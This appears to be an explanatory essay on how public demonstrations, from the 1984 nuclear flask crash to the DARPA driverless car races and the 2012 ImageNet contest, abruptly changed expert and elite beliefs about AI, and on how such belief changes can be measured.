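# How public demonstrations have abruptly changed expert and elite beliefs about AI

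## What counts as a demonstration and how belief change is measured

A public demonstration shows what a system can do in a way that lets people other than its makers watch, check or try it. Examples in artificial intelligence include driverless vehicle races, board-game matches, free chatbots and mathematical proofs. Some changed what researchers, officials and investors believed about the field within days or months, although much of the underlying progress was already published or on sale. Others persuaded people of things that turned out to be false.

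Gaps between what specialists know and what other people believe also exist outside AI. In the early 1980s Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board carried spent nuclear fuel by rail in containers called flasks. The board held that the flasks were safe, but much of the public did not believe it. So in 1984 the board drove a diesel train into a flask at a hundred miles an hour while millions watched on television, as Collins and Pinch (2002) recount in *Crash!*. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020) reports that the 140-ton locomotive hit a flask pressurised to 100 pounds per square inch, and that the flask lost 0.29 pounds per square inch of pressure. Engineers could have learned nearly all of this from conventional tests, according to IFLScience's *On July 17 1984 millions of people tuned in to watch*. But the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall,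 said the public had asked to "see you actually do it".

### Kinds of demonstration

Claude Rosental, a sociologist who studies public demonstrations, lists several senses of the word "demonstration" in a chapter of Eckel, Ernst and Schröter's *Tech* (2023): a proof, a political protest, the display of an emotion or intention, and the act of showing something to an audience in order to explain, interest or impress. A technology "demo" is a demonstration in the last sense. A published mathematical proof written by AI is also one in the first sense, since it proves a theorem as well as showing what the system can do.

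What separates one AI demonstration from another is mostly how much the maker settles beforehand. The table runs from least to most.

| Kind | What the maker settles | What outsiders can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest with an uncertain outcome | Its own entry | How rival entries do on a task that an organiser sets; all may fail | The vehicle races of DARPA, the US military's research agency |
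| Live match | The system, the opponent and many of the terms | Who wins, move by move | AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, against Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Product anyone can try | The version, its limits and the release date | How it handles questions of their own choosing | The chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 |
| Checkable proof | Which result to publish and which failures to leave out | Whether the published result is correct | The AI proofs of 2026 |
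| Restricted showing | Who gets access and on what terms | A great deal for the few inside; for the rest, what those few report | Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Rehearsed show | The task, the inputs and the script | Whether the show runs | The machine translation demonstration of 1954 |

This order is rough. The result of a proof is already settled when the proof appears, yet readers can go on checking it for years, which they can't do with a match. Some events also belong in two places in the order. Eckel and colleagues describe the AlphaGo match as a demonstration "wrapped as a competition". Its result was open, but the match was also a showcase for AlphaGo's maker.

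Rosental's chapter describes a heavily rehearsed demonstration in detail. At a 2020 investment summit in Jerusalem with more than 23,000 registered participants, a company presented a Wi-Fi box that worked as a radar and could detect when an old person fell at home. The presentation lasted ten minutes and fifty seconds, including a demo of a little over three minutes. An actor, whom the presenter introduced as an eighty-year-old named John, walked to a sofa, sat, stood up and fell over. One screen showed a red dot following him, and another showed a call to his son. The audience saw the device detect one fall, by one man, on a bare stage, at a moment the company had chosen. The demo didn't show how many falls the box misses or how often it raises false alarms, which a buyer would need to know.

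A show like this still carries some information, because it can go wrong. At Tesla's 2019 Cybertruck presentation, a metal ball broke glass that was supposed to withstand it. Demos also serve purposes other than persuasion. Rosental watched investors use them to decide where to invest, and journalists use them as material for enthusiastic stories. The organisers had scheduled more than a thousand one-to-one meetings in advance. A demo that would not satisfy an engineer can therefore still lead to investment by bringing people together.

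### Boyle's witnesses

Convincing people who could not run the machine themselves was already a practical problem in the 1660s. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) studies how the natural philosopher Robert Boyle won acceptance for his experiments with an air pump, which used a piston to draw air out of a glass vessel. The pump leaked and was hard to operate, and few people could afford one. Shapin could trace perhaps seven from the decade after its invention, so nearly everyone who came to believe Boyle's results had to do so without owning a pump.

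Boyle's answer was to increase the number of witnesses. The early experimental trials took place in the public rooms of the Royal Society, and Boyle's collaborator Robert Hooke drafted rules under which those present would sign a register of what they had seen. For the most important trials, Boyle named the witnesses and gave their qualifications. The reasoning came from the law courts, where two witnesses could ordinarily convict a man of murder but one could not. Social rank also mattered, as contemporaries counted Oxford professors as better witnesses than Oxfordshire peasants. Shapin's companion study, *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, examines who attended such trials and on what terms they were admitted. Both questions apply just as much to an AI model that only selected organisations may use.

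Boyle also hoped that readers would repeat the experiments, but this mostly failed. About seven years after the first trials, he had heard of only one or two other working pumps. A third method, which Shapin calls "virtual witnessing", did work. It relied on reports so detailed that readers could picture the experiment and feel no need to see or repeat it. Boyle deliberately wrote at great length, paid for engravings that showed the actual pump with shading and cut-away parts, and reported leaks and failed trials, since a man who admits failures seems less likely to be hiding any. Because readers could become witnesses at home, there was no limit on the number of witnesses.

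Most people who changed their minds about an AI system were virtual witnesses in this sense. They read a technical report, a transcript or a journalist's account, or watched a recording. One weakness of this method, as Shapin points out, is that even a very long report must leave out some circumstances that might affect the result.

Boyle had another habit that is useful for judging AI demonstrations. In *New Experiments* (1660), he visibly separated his account of what happened from his discussion of what it meant, and he spoke confidently only about the former. In the train crash, the matter of fact was that one flask lost 0.29 pounds of pressure in one collision. Marshall's claim afterwards that people "shouldn't worry at all" about the transport of spent fuel was an interpretation that went well beyond that fact.

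### Experiment, display and distance

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, used the train crash in a 1988 paper, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*, to distinguish experiments from demonstrations, which look alike on television. The people running an experiment do not know how it will come out, and specialists may dispute what the result means. In a demonstration or display, skilled people have already arranged the result in order to convince an audience. The flask crash looked like an experiment but served as a display. Collins's "demonstration" is narrower than "public demonstration", which includes contests and matches with open results, so "display" is the safer word for the arranged kind. An open trial would have taught its audience something whatever the result. A successful display provides much less evidence about cases its makers did not stage, so viewers who mistake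 it for an open trial will believe too much.

Distance from the research makes this worse. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) picture a scientific controversy as a target. At the centre is the "core-set", the scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on the dispute, often only a dozen of them. The wider scientific community forms the next ring, and the public forms the ring outside that. Collins and Evans argue that in the short term certainty is highest in the wider scientific community. Core scientists hear every counter-argument from their rivals and settle slowly, while outsiders get condensed accounts from colleagues, journals and the press. Outsiders also have to make decisions, such as whether to fund a line of research, and a yes-or-no decision can't reflect small doubts.

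The slogan for this is "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins says that a piece of science looks more decisively perfect, or more decisively wrong, from further away. Outsiders may therefore dismiss a technology too firmly before a demonstration and embrace it too firmly afterwards. The form of the display can add to the effect. Collins and Evans wrote a 2008 paper on Hawk-Eye, the system that reconstructs a ball's path in tennis and cricket. In the abstract, on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, they warn that naïve viewers may overrate such devices because the clean picture on the screen hides the measurement error.

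Collins and Evans built their model on subjects such as the detection of gravitational waves, which outsiders cannot examine for themselves. But millions of people can put their own questions to a chatbot, and some will find failures that its makers missed. How far enchantment carries over to AI therefore needs to be checked case by case.

### Whose beliefs

Expert beliefs are what researchers in the relevant technical field expect or hold possible. Elite beliefs are those of people who control money, law or institutions, such as officials, executives, investors and generals. Public beliefs are those of everyone else. In deciding who counts as an expert, Collins and Evans treat scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary citizens, so a physicist's astonishment at a language model is not evidence about expert belief. Some people belong to two groups. The head of an AI company may be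 a trained researcher who is also raising money, which makes it hard to assign their public statements to either role.

Belief differs from attention. Millions watched the flask survive, and Marshall told the cameras that viewers ought to be convinced, but the size of the audience doesn't show whether anyone was. Counts of headlines, searches and downloads have the same limit. In the written record, a new willingness to speak also looks just like a change of belief. A researcher may have held a view for years but kept it quiet for fear of looking foolish, then voiced it once everybody had seen the same event and knew that the others had too.

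### What the measures can show

Repeated surveys that use the same question with similar people show how far the median answer moved and whether answers became more or less alike. But the rounds are often a year or more apart, which is too infrequent to tie a shift to a particular week, and many invited researchers never respond.

Dated forecasts are better for timing a change in belief. The forecaster's later memory can't distort a probability recorded before the event, and on forecasting platforms the probabilities can move within hours. However, the forecasters are volunteers who enjoy forecasting, and the questions are narrow. When a program wins a match, the probability that it will win goes to 100%, but this doesn't measure what people now expect of the next program.

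Share prices react within minutes, and traders lose money when they are wrong. But a share price reflects views about who will profit from a technology, interest rates and what other traders will do, as well as views about the technology itself. An AI company's shares can fall because a rival's system is impressive, even as investors come to think more highly of AI.

Budgets show that somebody was willing to pay. They also lag, since negotiations may have begun before the demonstration. And they show whether belief passed the threshold for spending more than how strong it was, because a ministry that puts the chance of a danger at one in ten may spend as much on it as a ministry that is sure.

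A change of research method is probably the best sign that an expert's beliefs have changed, because giving up familiar tools and spending months learning new ones takes much more effort than stating an opinion. But researchers also switch methods to win grants, satisfy reviewers or use free software, and adopting a method for one task does not commit them to larger claims about where the field is going.

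Official documents are dated and sometimes include reasons, but the stated reason may be a famous event even when drafting began months earlier for other reasons. A private memo from the week of the event is better evidence of belief change than the preamble to the eventual strategy.

### Hindsight and cause

Interviews and memoirs are the most vivid source on changes of mind, but also the least reliable. People who know how something turned out tend to overstate how likely it seemed beforehand, an error called hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested this in 1972 by asking people how probable various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union were, then later asking the same people to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. Storytelling can lead to the opposite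 error, because a change of mind makes a better story if nobody had thought the thing possible. The two errors do not reliably cancel, so only a record from before the event can settle what someone expected. Accounts of the events also become simpler over time. Collins remarks that historians who go back to classic experiments rarely find them as simple and clear-cut as they now look.

Good records of beliefs before and after a demonstration do not prove that it caused the change. Suppose that yearly surveys put the expected date of some AI milestone at 2050, then 2047, then 2044, and that after a celebrated demonstration the figure is 2036. The date moved eight years earlier, but the existing trend would account for three of those years, which leaves five to explain. A belief change is "abrupt" relative to this earlier trend. Even the five years may be due to a different sample, a new product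 released the same autumn, or technical papers that the respondents had read. One check is to look at a milestone on which the demonstration has no bearing. If its expected date also moved five years more than its trend predicted, something broader than the demonstration was affecting the forecasts.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that technical progress, rather than the demonstration, changed beliefs. Better systems make a demonstration possible, but they also change minds through channels such as papers and conference talks. Nobody can observe what would have happened with the same progress and no demonstration. The closest substitute is evidence from people who had the papers but missed the event, together with statements written within days that say what the writer had expected and which moment changed that expectation. Selection is also a problem, because historians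 remember the demonstrations after which opinion moved, while those that changed no minds left little trace. A set of famous cases can therefore show how a demonstration changes beliefs, but not how often one does.

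## The DARPA driverless vehicle races, 2004 to 2007

Between 2004 and 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first, across the Mojave Desert. Five finished a second desert race nineteen months later, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock city with moving traffic. Google then hired several of the engineers for the project that became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in driverless cars.

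### Expectations before the races

Congress was optimistic enough about unmanned vehicles to set the armed forces a goal, in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, that a third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The act, as quoted in a DARPA report to Congress (DARPA, 2006), referred to "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so vehicles steered by a distant soldier might have counted. But DARPA cited the goal as a reason to speed up work on vehicles that needed no operator.

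By 2002, more than a decade of military-funded research into driverless vehicles had produced only a few slow and clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Sebastian Thrun, who later led Stanford University's racing team, told the New Yorker that most of the contractors' demonstrations he saw ended in crashes and breakdowns within half a mile. Kohn quotes the remark in *The Brilliance within DARPA*.

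In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They argued that driving through city traffic was hard to automate because it was not routine in this sense. People do it easily, but nobody could write down the rules by which they see and react. Levy and Murnane made the same case in a 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, using the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. So many factors enter into the turn, they wrote, that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows (quoted in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*, 2012).

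The economists were more careful than some later summaries of their view suggest. They wrote about what computers could do "at present", and noted in a footnote to the 2003 paper that machines can often do such tasks if somebody controls the surroundings. In another footnote, they mentioned software that recognises patterns instead of following hand-written rules, but said it had played little part in the computer revolution so far.

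### How the races worked

DARPA offered $1 million in 2004, and $2 million in 2005, for the fastest vehicle to finish a desert course in under ten hours. The 2005 rules banned people and animals from the vehicles, which had to operate without human control. Each team first sent a video. DARPA staff then visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs over a 200-metre course. Forty-three teams went on to an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway, where the test course included a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite navigation signals. DARPA picked 23 of these teams as finalists.

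DARPA chose the task and the teams built the vehicles, whereas a company staging a demo usually chooses the task itself and rehearses it. In 2005, DARPA closed the area around the route to teams more than two months before the race. Two hours before the start, it gave each team a file with 2,935 GPS coordinates, the speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. DARPA staff followed every vehicle and could stop it remotely. In Collins's terms, the race was an open trial rather than a display, because nobody could arrange for a particular vehicle to finish.

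People still did some of the planning that a driver would do on the road. Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team had driven nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance in the Mojave, Scientific American reported. When the route file arrived, 13 editors checked it against satellite images and laser scans and marked where the team's two vehicles should slow down. But according to a published account of Stanford's vehicle, simply following the file's coordinates would probably have stopped it from finishing, and driving 66 centimetres further left on the cliff road near the end "would have been fatal in many places". Buntz (2025) quotes the passage in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*.

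DARPA also kept one important freedom, because it decided how hard the course would be.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | Streets of a former air force base |
| Human-driven traffic | None | None | 30 cars |
| Applications | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | About 7 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | Just over 4 hours |
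| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million, Stanford | $2 million, Carnegie Mellon |

### The failure of 2004

Eight of the 15 vehicles in the first race failed to travel a mile, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2004). Carnegie Mellon's Hummer went furthest, but it broke off its front fender and lost its sensors, leaving it only satellite coordinates to steer by. It then veered off course and got stuck on a rock, and rubber torn from its tyres caught fire near the engine, according to Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004).

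Much of the press judged the technology by the race. In *DARPA's GRAND CHALLENGE* (2004), the defence trade publication BATTLESPACE Updates ran a headline saying that the event demonstrated the "immaturity of robot technology". A June 2004 article was titled "DARPA's Debacle in the Desert". DARPA officials were much more positive. Thomas Strat, the event's deputy program manager, called the performances "extremely impressive", and the agency's director, Anthony Tether, said it "didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course", in Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004).

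Tether had a point, though his remark sounds like an excuse. DARPA had announced the race only 13 months earlier, and teams with so little time would probably have failed whether a solution was two years away or twenty. Their failure was therefore weak evidence of how long a solution would take. The press was right that robots could not cross a desert in March 2004, but anyone who concluded that they would be unable to for many years was proved wrong within 19 months.

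Applications for the second race rose by 84 percent despite the first race's failure, and 160 of the 195 applicants were new. The doubled prize presumably helped.

### The 2005 race and DARPA's report

Stanford's modified Volkswagen, Stanley, won the second race at an average of 19.1 miles an hour. Three more vehicles finished within ten hours. A fifth, a truck weighing about 15 tons, idled overnight in the desert and finished the next day. All but one of the 23 finalists went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. The routes differed, so an easier course may explain some of the improvement, but hardly all of it.

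The way Stanley drove also mattered for the economists' argument. They were probably right that nobody could write the rules by hand, but machine learning made that unnecessary. Stanley used it to pick out smooth road ahead in its camera's view, and accelerated when it found some, so its programmers did not have to write down everything that makes a road look smooth. DARPA described the race as largely a contest of software that learned from repeated exposure how passable and impassable ground appears to sensors.

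The race cost DARPA about $7.8 million plus the prize, and the agency had wanted it to change minds. The 2006 report to Congress listed among its goals a vehicle that could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds, because success "could shift perceptions within the technical and operational communities". In December 2005 DARPA displayed the five finishers in the Pentagon's inner courtyard to promote acceptance of unmanned ground vehicles among defence staff. The report concluded that the demonstration had "changed thinking about autonomous ground vehicle capabilities".

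This is DARPA's judgement of its own event, written for Congress, which had authorised the prizes. That authority was due to lapse in September 2007, so DARPA had good reason to describe the race as a success. Its evidence was also thin. DARPA listed many newspapers and broadcasters that had covered the race, which shows attention. It also reported that newcomers had sent it numerous proposals and that applicants to graduate engineering courses were citing the race. These are better signs because they involve effort, but they show enthusiasm for the field more than a changed view of what vehicles could do. DARPA gave no counts and did not record what any officer had expected beforehand.

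Some independent evidence supports the claim about experts. The result surprised "some veteran roboticists" who had predicted that the challenge would go unmet for years, according to Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder* (2006). The magazine's reporter had spent time embedded with the Red Team and knew the field, but "some" could mean only a few people. Investors may have acted even earlier. Thrun and the Red Team's leader, William Whittaker, both said that commercial investors had made them lucrative offers in the days before the race. If so, people who could follow the preparations closely had already changed their minds and learned little from the race itself.

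The demonstration is also unusually hard to separate from technical progress in these races. DARPA's prize attracted teams who then built better vehicles, so the contest produced much of the progress it displayed.

### Traffic in 2007

The Urban Challenge of November 2007 tested driving among other moving cars, which neither desert race had done. DARPA gave the 11 finalists a map of the course two days ahead, but the list of places to visit only five minutes before launch. The vehicles had to obey California's driving rules while sharing the course with 30 Ford Tauruses driven by professionals. Almost half the field was out by mid-morning. Cornell's and MIT's vehicles bumped into each other at low speed, and one entry drove off the road into a carport. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon's, named Boss, won.

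More than 2,000 people attended the final, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, according to New Equipment Digest (2017). They saw vehicles handle junctions and traffic jams, which was much closer to the task the economists had thought difficult. The surroundings were still artificial, because the public was kept off the streets and the pedestrians that the vehicles had to recognise in testing were dummies.

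DARPA's own accounts differ on which vehicle finished first. Its early account has Stanford's vehicle crossing the line at 1:43 pm and Boss a minute later. Its later timeline has Boss crossing at 1:43 and Stanford's vehicle nineteen minutes later. The discrepancy doesn't affect the official ranking, since judges also counted traffic violations, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on memories of the event.

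### Google's project and the economists' second thoughts

Google started its car project in early 2009. Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers to make a car drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). Thrun led the project, and his first five hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge.

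Page was interested in automated cars before the races, so the 2007 race may not have been what convinced him. They were one of the topics he considered as a Stanford student before he settled on web search, and he had talked about them for years with Google's chief executive, according to Fortune's *Larry Page almost skipped web search for automated cars* (2011). The races did give him a group of people who had built such vehicles and a public ranking of how well they had done it. Thrun seems to have been harder to persuade. In StationLM's summary of a Freakonomics Radio episode, he recalls that he, "the world expert on self-driving cars", at first resisted Page's idea. This is a memory from long afterwards and it makes a good story, so it may not be reliable, but it suggests that winning in the desert had not convinced Thrun that cars could drive themselves on city streets.

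Carmakers drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. General Motors was Carnegie Mellon's lead sponsor in 2007, but Larry Burns, who was then General Motors' head of research, told New Equipment Digest that car company chiefs expected the technology to evolve "maybe in the 2030 to 2040 timeframe". Money as well as belief shaped how the companies responded. The 2008 recession nearly destroyed the American car industry, and General Motors filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009, while Google had cash to spend.

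For people outside robotics, the turning point came in October 2010, when Google announced that its cars had driven more than 1,000 miles with no human involvement and 140,000 with only occasional help. Brad Templeton wrote in *Google robocar breakthrough*, published on Brad Ideas, that this had come sooner than he "and many others had predicted". The writer Nicholas Carr, quoted by Farnam Street, dated the change in thinking to "that fateful October day".

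Two other economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, revised the earlier view in their 2011 book, *Race Against the Machine*. In the excerpt that WBUR published, they wrote that the 2004 race had supported Levy and Murnane, but that by 2010 the challenge of driving on populated roads had "largely been met". Their account goes directly from the 2004 failure to Google's announcement, leaving out the 2007 race, in which vehicles drove themselves through traffic before thousands of spectators and on a live webcast. The races may well have changed beliefs among roboticists and at Google while having little effect on economists, who noticed when a famous company announced results on public roads.

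Google's announcement was weaker evidence than the race in one respect, because outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of its test drives. Much also remained unsolved. Fortune's *Would you let Google drive you to work* (2010) reported that drivers took over only in "extraordinary incidents", but its examples, a cyclist running a red light and a car backing up down the street, are ordinary events in a city.

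Levy and Murnane (2013), in *Dancing with Robots*, conceded less than Brynjolfsson and McAfee did. They argued that Google had simplified the job by giving the car hand-edited maps of a limited set of roads and a human driver for emergencies. In their example, a softball rolls into the street. A collision sensor detects a small, harmless object, but an experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after it. They were closer to the truth about the technology of the time than the economists who thought the problem was mostly solved.

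### Possible and soon

The races gave good grounds for believing that a computer could drive a vehicle for hours over unfamiliar ground, and later that it could do so among other cars. Those beliefs were right, but predictions of when driverless vehicles would be in common use were much less accurate.

The armed forces missed the goal of making a third of the combat fleet driverless by 2015. DARPA (2014) was still listing Marine Corps vehicles among efforts "to improve upon and deploy" the technology. Congress had set the target before the races began, so the races were not responsible for it, but they did not lead the armed forces to meet it.

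Civilian forecasts also missed their dates. Three days after the 2004 race, Robotic Nation's *Robots are unable to meet DARPA's Grand Challenge* (2004) predicted that robots would drive trucks better than people in "15 years or so", or about 2019. A reporter who had watched the race later wrote in *The Day Vehicles Started Driving Themselves* that an estimate of as many as 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 was optimistic but plausible. Chris Urmson, who led the Boss team and then joined Google, became known for predicting that driverless cars would arrive before his son was old enough for a licence. In 2017, when his son was 14, Urmson admitted that "we're still working on it".

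Thrun had been more cautious. In 2010 he said that deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). He gave only a minimum, which is harder to get wrong than a specific date.

DARPA's 2005 results show why proof that a vehicle could drive itself was a poor guide to how soon driverless vehicles would be ready for commercial use. The 23 vehicles covered about 1,110 miles between them and 18 failed to finish, roughly one race-ending failure every 60 miles. A single finisher proves that the course can be driven, but a taxi company needs failures to be extremely rare over millions of miles, in conditions no organiser has selected. Urmson told New Equipment Digest that it is "comparatively easy to get to the point where it mostly works", and that making it work all the time is the hard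 part.

Law and public opinion also take time to change. Karen Levy, in *RoboTruckers*, expects automated trucking to arrive gradually. She points out that truckers also secure loads, inspect their vehicles and deal with customers, and that a fatal crash in 2018 led Arizona to ban Uber's tests there.

Driverless taxis eventually became an ordinary service in some places. By October 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and had logged 96 million miles with no human driver, according to Buntz. The Chinese service Apollo Go had passed 11 million total rides, while Tesla had only a small pilot in Austin. The vehicles of 2007 could not have come close to providing Waymo's service, but nearly eighteen years after Boss won, robotaxis still covered only a limited set of cities. The dates Burns attributed to car company chiefs,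 2030 to 2040, were too late for robotaxis but may yet prove more accurate than 2020 for driverless cars in general.

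## The ImageNet contest of 2012

In autumn 2012, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, won an annual image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections adjust as it sees examples. Most researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with interpreting images, had dismissed neural networks. Specialists argued over the results, a table of error rates, and the demonstration changed the field. Two years later, almost every team in the contest used neural networks.

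### How the contest worked

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and then Stanford, completed it in 2009 by paying online workers to check the labels. A mentor had told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Other critics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object when programs could not recognise even one well. Li turned part of the collection into a contest in 2010 to get researchers interested.

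*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, a retrospective by the organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describes the rules. Each team received about 1.2 million training images, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and a set of new test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Teams submitted their programs' guesses and learned the results when the competition closed, so nobody could tune a program to the answers.

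The main score was the top-5 error, the percentage of test images for which all five of a program's guesses missed the label. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label but might show several things. If a picture showed a strawberry and an apple but was labelled "strawberry", a program that guessed apple, bowl, strawberry, plate and cherry was right, because one guess matched. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5 percent.

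### Neural networks before the contest

Most vision systems of the time, including the contest winners in 2010 and 2011, worked in two stages. Researchers first designed "features" by hand, such as the number of edges running in each direction in each patch of the image. A statistical program then learned which combinations of features went with which label.

A convolutional neural network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, learns the features as well. Yann LeCun had made such networks practical in the 1990s, and at one point his system read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. But the networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers abandoned them.

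Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the resulting prejudice in a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so taught researchers nothing about how to design a vision system. They write that most vision researchers assumed a neural network could never learn to classify objects in natural images from only the images and the names of the objects in them.

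The winners wrote this after the event, but other accounts agree about the general mood. *Deep Nets* (2018), a critical review of neural networks in vision, acknowledges that papers about them were sometimes hard to publish. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep learning revolution, many in machine learning thought deep networks (those with many layers) were computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. Li, who had no stake in neural networks, remembers that most colleagues saw them as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

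A minority of experts, though, already believed in deep learning before the contest. IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) notes that LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford organised a summer school on the subject in 2012.

### The result

| Year | Teams | Winner | Winner's top-5 error | Runner-up's top-5 error | Entries using deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | 33.6% | None |
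| 2011 | 4 | Xerox's European laboratory and a partner | 25.8% | 31.0% | None |
| 2012 | 6 | University of Toronto | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) | 26.2% | One team's |
| 2013 | 24 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7% | 13.0% | The "vast majority" |
| 2014 | 36 | Google | 6.7% | 7.3% | Almost all teams' |

Toronto's error rate is usually given as 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, the University of Tokyo. The 15.3 percent entry was also trained on ImageNet pictures outside the contest's training set, so Toronto's other entry, at 16.4 percent, is the fairer comparison. Both entries averaged the guesses of several networks, but even a single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent.

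The winning error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and the same fall again would have brought it to about 23 percent in 2012. Instead it fell by 9.4 points. Without Toronto, the best score would have been slightly worse than the year before. Xerox's laboratory, the 2011 winner, entered again and had 27.1 percent error. Two earlier contests make a very short trend, and the organisers had changed some of the categories, so small movements mean little. But Toronto beat the runner-up, Tokyo, by about ten points, while earlier winners had led by about five. Luck in the choice of test images can't explain Toronto's lead. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled those images and put Toronto's error between 16.0 and 16.8 percent, and Tokyo's between 25.7 and 26.7 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence.

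The Toronto network, later named AlexNet after Krizhevsky, learned its features directly from the pixels. Its design was similar to LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. Krizhevsky trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house.

### The argument in Florence

The organisers presented the results at a workshop during the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence in October 2012. Li had planned to stay in California with her baby, but flew over after seeing the score. Krizhevsky spoke to a standing-room-only audience. Afterwards LeCun stood up and called the network "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", according to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI. LeCun had worked on such networks for more than twenty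 years, so this was not a change of mind. Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, published by the Computer History Museum, that veteran vision researchers were unconvinced.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), a technical report from November 2013 and so closer to the event, says that participants "vigorously debated" the significance of the result. It reduces the dispute to how far the result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC, an older and better established contest with 20 categories. Detection means finding every object of interest in a picture and drawing a box around each. A program that only has to label a picture may recognise a boat mainly from the water around it, but it can't locate the boat that way.

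The sceptics' question was reasonable, because the network had learned from more than a million images and PASCAL VOC had only about 20,000. A network that large might have memorised so small a set. But there was already some evidence that the network could locate objects, since Toronto had also won a task that required drawing a box around one object per image, with an error of 34.2 percent against 50.0 percent for the University of Oxford.

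Girshick and colleagues, at Berkeley, got round the shortage by training a copy of the network on ImageNet first and then adjusting it on PASCAL images. Their system picked out about 2,000 regions of each picture that might contain an object, stretched each to a fixed size and ran it through the network. A simpler program then decided what, if anything, each region showed. Detection scores, which rewarded finding objects and penalised false alarms, had improved only slowly from 2010 to 2012. In an updated version of the report, the Berkeley system scores 53.7 percent on the 2010 PASCAL test, compared with 35.1 percent for an earlier system that picked regions the same way but used hand-designed features. A neural network had won on the test that mattered to the sceptics about a year after they named it.

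### How far the field moved

The contest entries are the best measure of the change. Only one team used deep networks in 2012, but the vast majority of entries did in 2013. This doesn't show that the same people changed their minds. The 2013 contest had 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined (21). Many of the 2013 teams were therefore newcomers who may never have believed in hand-designed features. Contestants also have a reason to copy the previous year's winner, whatever they think of the method's future.

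Some entrants did switch to neural networks after 2012. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford were on a team that entered hand-designed features that year and had an error rate of 27.0 percent. In 2014 they entered neural networks with up to 19 layers, came second in classification and won the single-object localization task. Entrants were slower to switch in object detection. The University of Amsterdam won the contest's first detection task in 2013 with hand-designed features, using a neural network only to adjust the scores.

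Hsu writes that almost none of the leading vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards, but gives no counts. The winners say the field switched "over the next year or two". In 2013, LeCun and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning. The computation behind leading AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and roughly every three and a half months afterwards, according to an OpenAI analysis that Dotan and Milli (2019) cite in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*.

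Technology companies moved quickly too. Hinton and the two students formed a company, DNNresearch, hoping that a large firm would buy it in order to hire them, and within months Google bought it for $44 million. In December 2013 Facebook announced that LeCun would head its new AI laboratory, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended a machine learning conference. In the blog post *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS*, subtitled "my brain melts", the researcher Braun (2013) called Zuckerberg's attendance "pretty remarkable".

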